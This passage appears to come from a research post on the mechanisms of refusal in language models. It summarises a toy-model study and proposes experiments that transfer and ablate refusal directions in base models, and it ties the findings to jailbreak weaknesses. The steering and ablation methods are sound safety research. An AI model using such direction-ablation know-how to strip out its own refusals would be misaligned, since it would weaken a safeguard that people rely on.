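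Bruijns and colleagues pretrained some models on a balanced curriculum, with both tasks equally frequent throughout, and others on an imbalanced one, in which one task made up 90% of the data at first and 50% by the end. They then fine-tuned the models to answer one task with a special refusal token while still completing the other. They used only models that had learned both tasks well, which left all 100 from the imbalanced curriculum and 22 of the 100 from the balanced one.

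All the models learned to refuse the chosen task, but during fine-tuning the balanced models also refused many examples of the other task, while the imbalanced models rarely did. This difference came from how pretraining had organised the two tasks. In the balanced models, ablating the second layer's attention cut accuracy to about half on both tasks, so both relied on it. In the imbalanced models, the same ablation cut accuracy to 2% on copying the first symbol but left it at 99% on copying the last.

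Copying activations between inputs then showed that the fine-tuned models produced refusals in the same parts of the second layer that had carried out the copying tasks before fine-tuning. Only attention contributed in the balanced models, while both attention and the MLP contributed in the imbalanced models.

In this case, fine-tuning clearly used pretrained components to produce a kind of refusal that pretraining never taught. A chat model's refusals can therefore run through components of its base model even if the base model never learned to refuse. Pretraining can also determine which requests a model wrongly refuses, even when the model learned to refuse only in fine-tuning. That could help explain why chat models from the same pretraining run have such similar weaknesses to jailbreaks.

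The models are tiny, and a special token is much simpler than an apology in English. Bruijns and colleagues also traced components and did not move a refusal direction back into the pretrained model. A larger version of their experiment could include that step.

### A refusal that no pretraining text contains

The clearest test would be to train a base model to refuse questions about a topic that nobody refuses to discuss, such as suspension bridges, and then try the resulting direction in the original base model. The original model cannot have learned this refusal in pretraining, so if the direction works there too, it must work for some other reason.

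Researchers would make two chat models from the same base model. They would train one to refuse questions about bridges and answer everything else, including questions about related topics such as tunnels. They would train the other to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Both training sets would contain the same number of refusals, the same opening phrases for those refusals, and the same ordinary conversations. The base model should have no safety training, unlike the starting model in the chemistry experiment.

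Before training, the researchers should search the pretraining data for refusals to answer questions about bridges, which is possible with an open model such as Olmo. They should also sample many replies from the base model to check that it does not refuse such questions. They should repeat the experiment with several topics, because a single topic might be unusual.

The researchers then extract a refusal direction from each chat model and add each direction to the base model while it answers requests about unrelated, harmless subjects. The bridge direction has a part that represents bridges and a part that produces an apology. The harm direction has a part that represents harm and, if training worked similarly, a matching part that produces an apology. Making the base model's activations more like those for bridges should not make it refuse, while making them more like those for harm should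 do so only if the base model already connects harm with refusal.

| Bridge direction in the base model | Harm direction in the base model | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Causes refusals | Causes about as many | Transfer needs only a shared basis and pretrained phrases, so it is no evidence that the base model refused harm |
| Causes few or none | Causes many | The base model probably had a link from harm to refusal |
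| Causes some | Causes clearly more | Both explanations contribute, and the difference estimates the effect of the pretrained link |
| Causes few or none | Causes few or none | Fine-tuning changed the later layers too much for transfer, or added too weak a direction |
| Causes many | Causes few or none | The two rounds of training built refusal differently, so the comparison needs repeating with better matching |

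The main danger is that the two apology parts differ in strength. Harmful requests vary more than questions about bridges, so training might push their activations less consistently. Researchers could adjust for this by scaling each direction until both cause the same refusal rate in their own chat models, then using those strengths in the base model without further tuning.

Training a model to begin every refusal about bridges with an unrelated word, such as "Marble", would test Labunets's explanation. If adding the direction then made the base model start its replies with "Marble", transfer would follow from training on almost any repeated opening. Such transfer would not show that the base model had learned in pretraining to answer questions about bridges that way.

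The bridge direction would also be useful in base models that refuse harmful requests unaided, such as the Qwen and Gemma models that Kissane and colleagues tested. It represents refusal without harmfulness, and the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts cannot separate the two. If ablating it stopped the base model's refusals of harmful requests, those refusals would depend on the same apology component that fine-tuning uses. If they continued, fine-tuning would have produced refusals through a different mechanism from the one the base model already had.

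Training speed could also provide evidence. A base model that already connects harm with refusal should need fewer examples to learn to refuse new harmful requests than to learn to refuse new questions about an arbitrary topic. This comparison does not use directions, so a shared basis could not explain the result. The arbitrary topic would have to be as broad and as easy to recognise as harm, because otherwise the model might learn one sooner just because it is the easier category.
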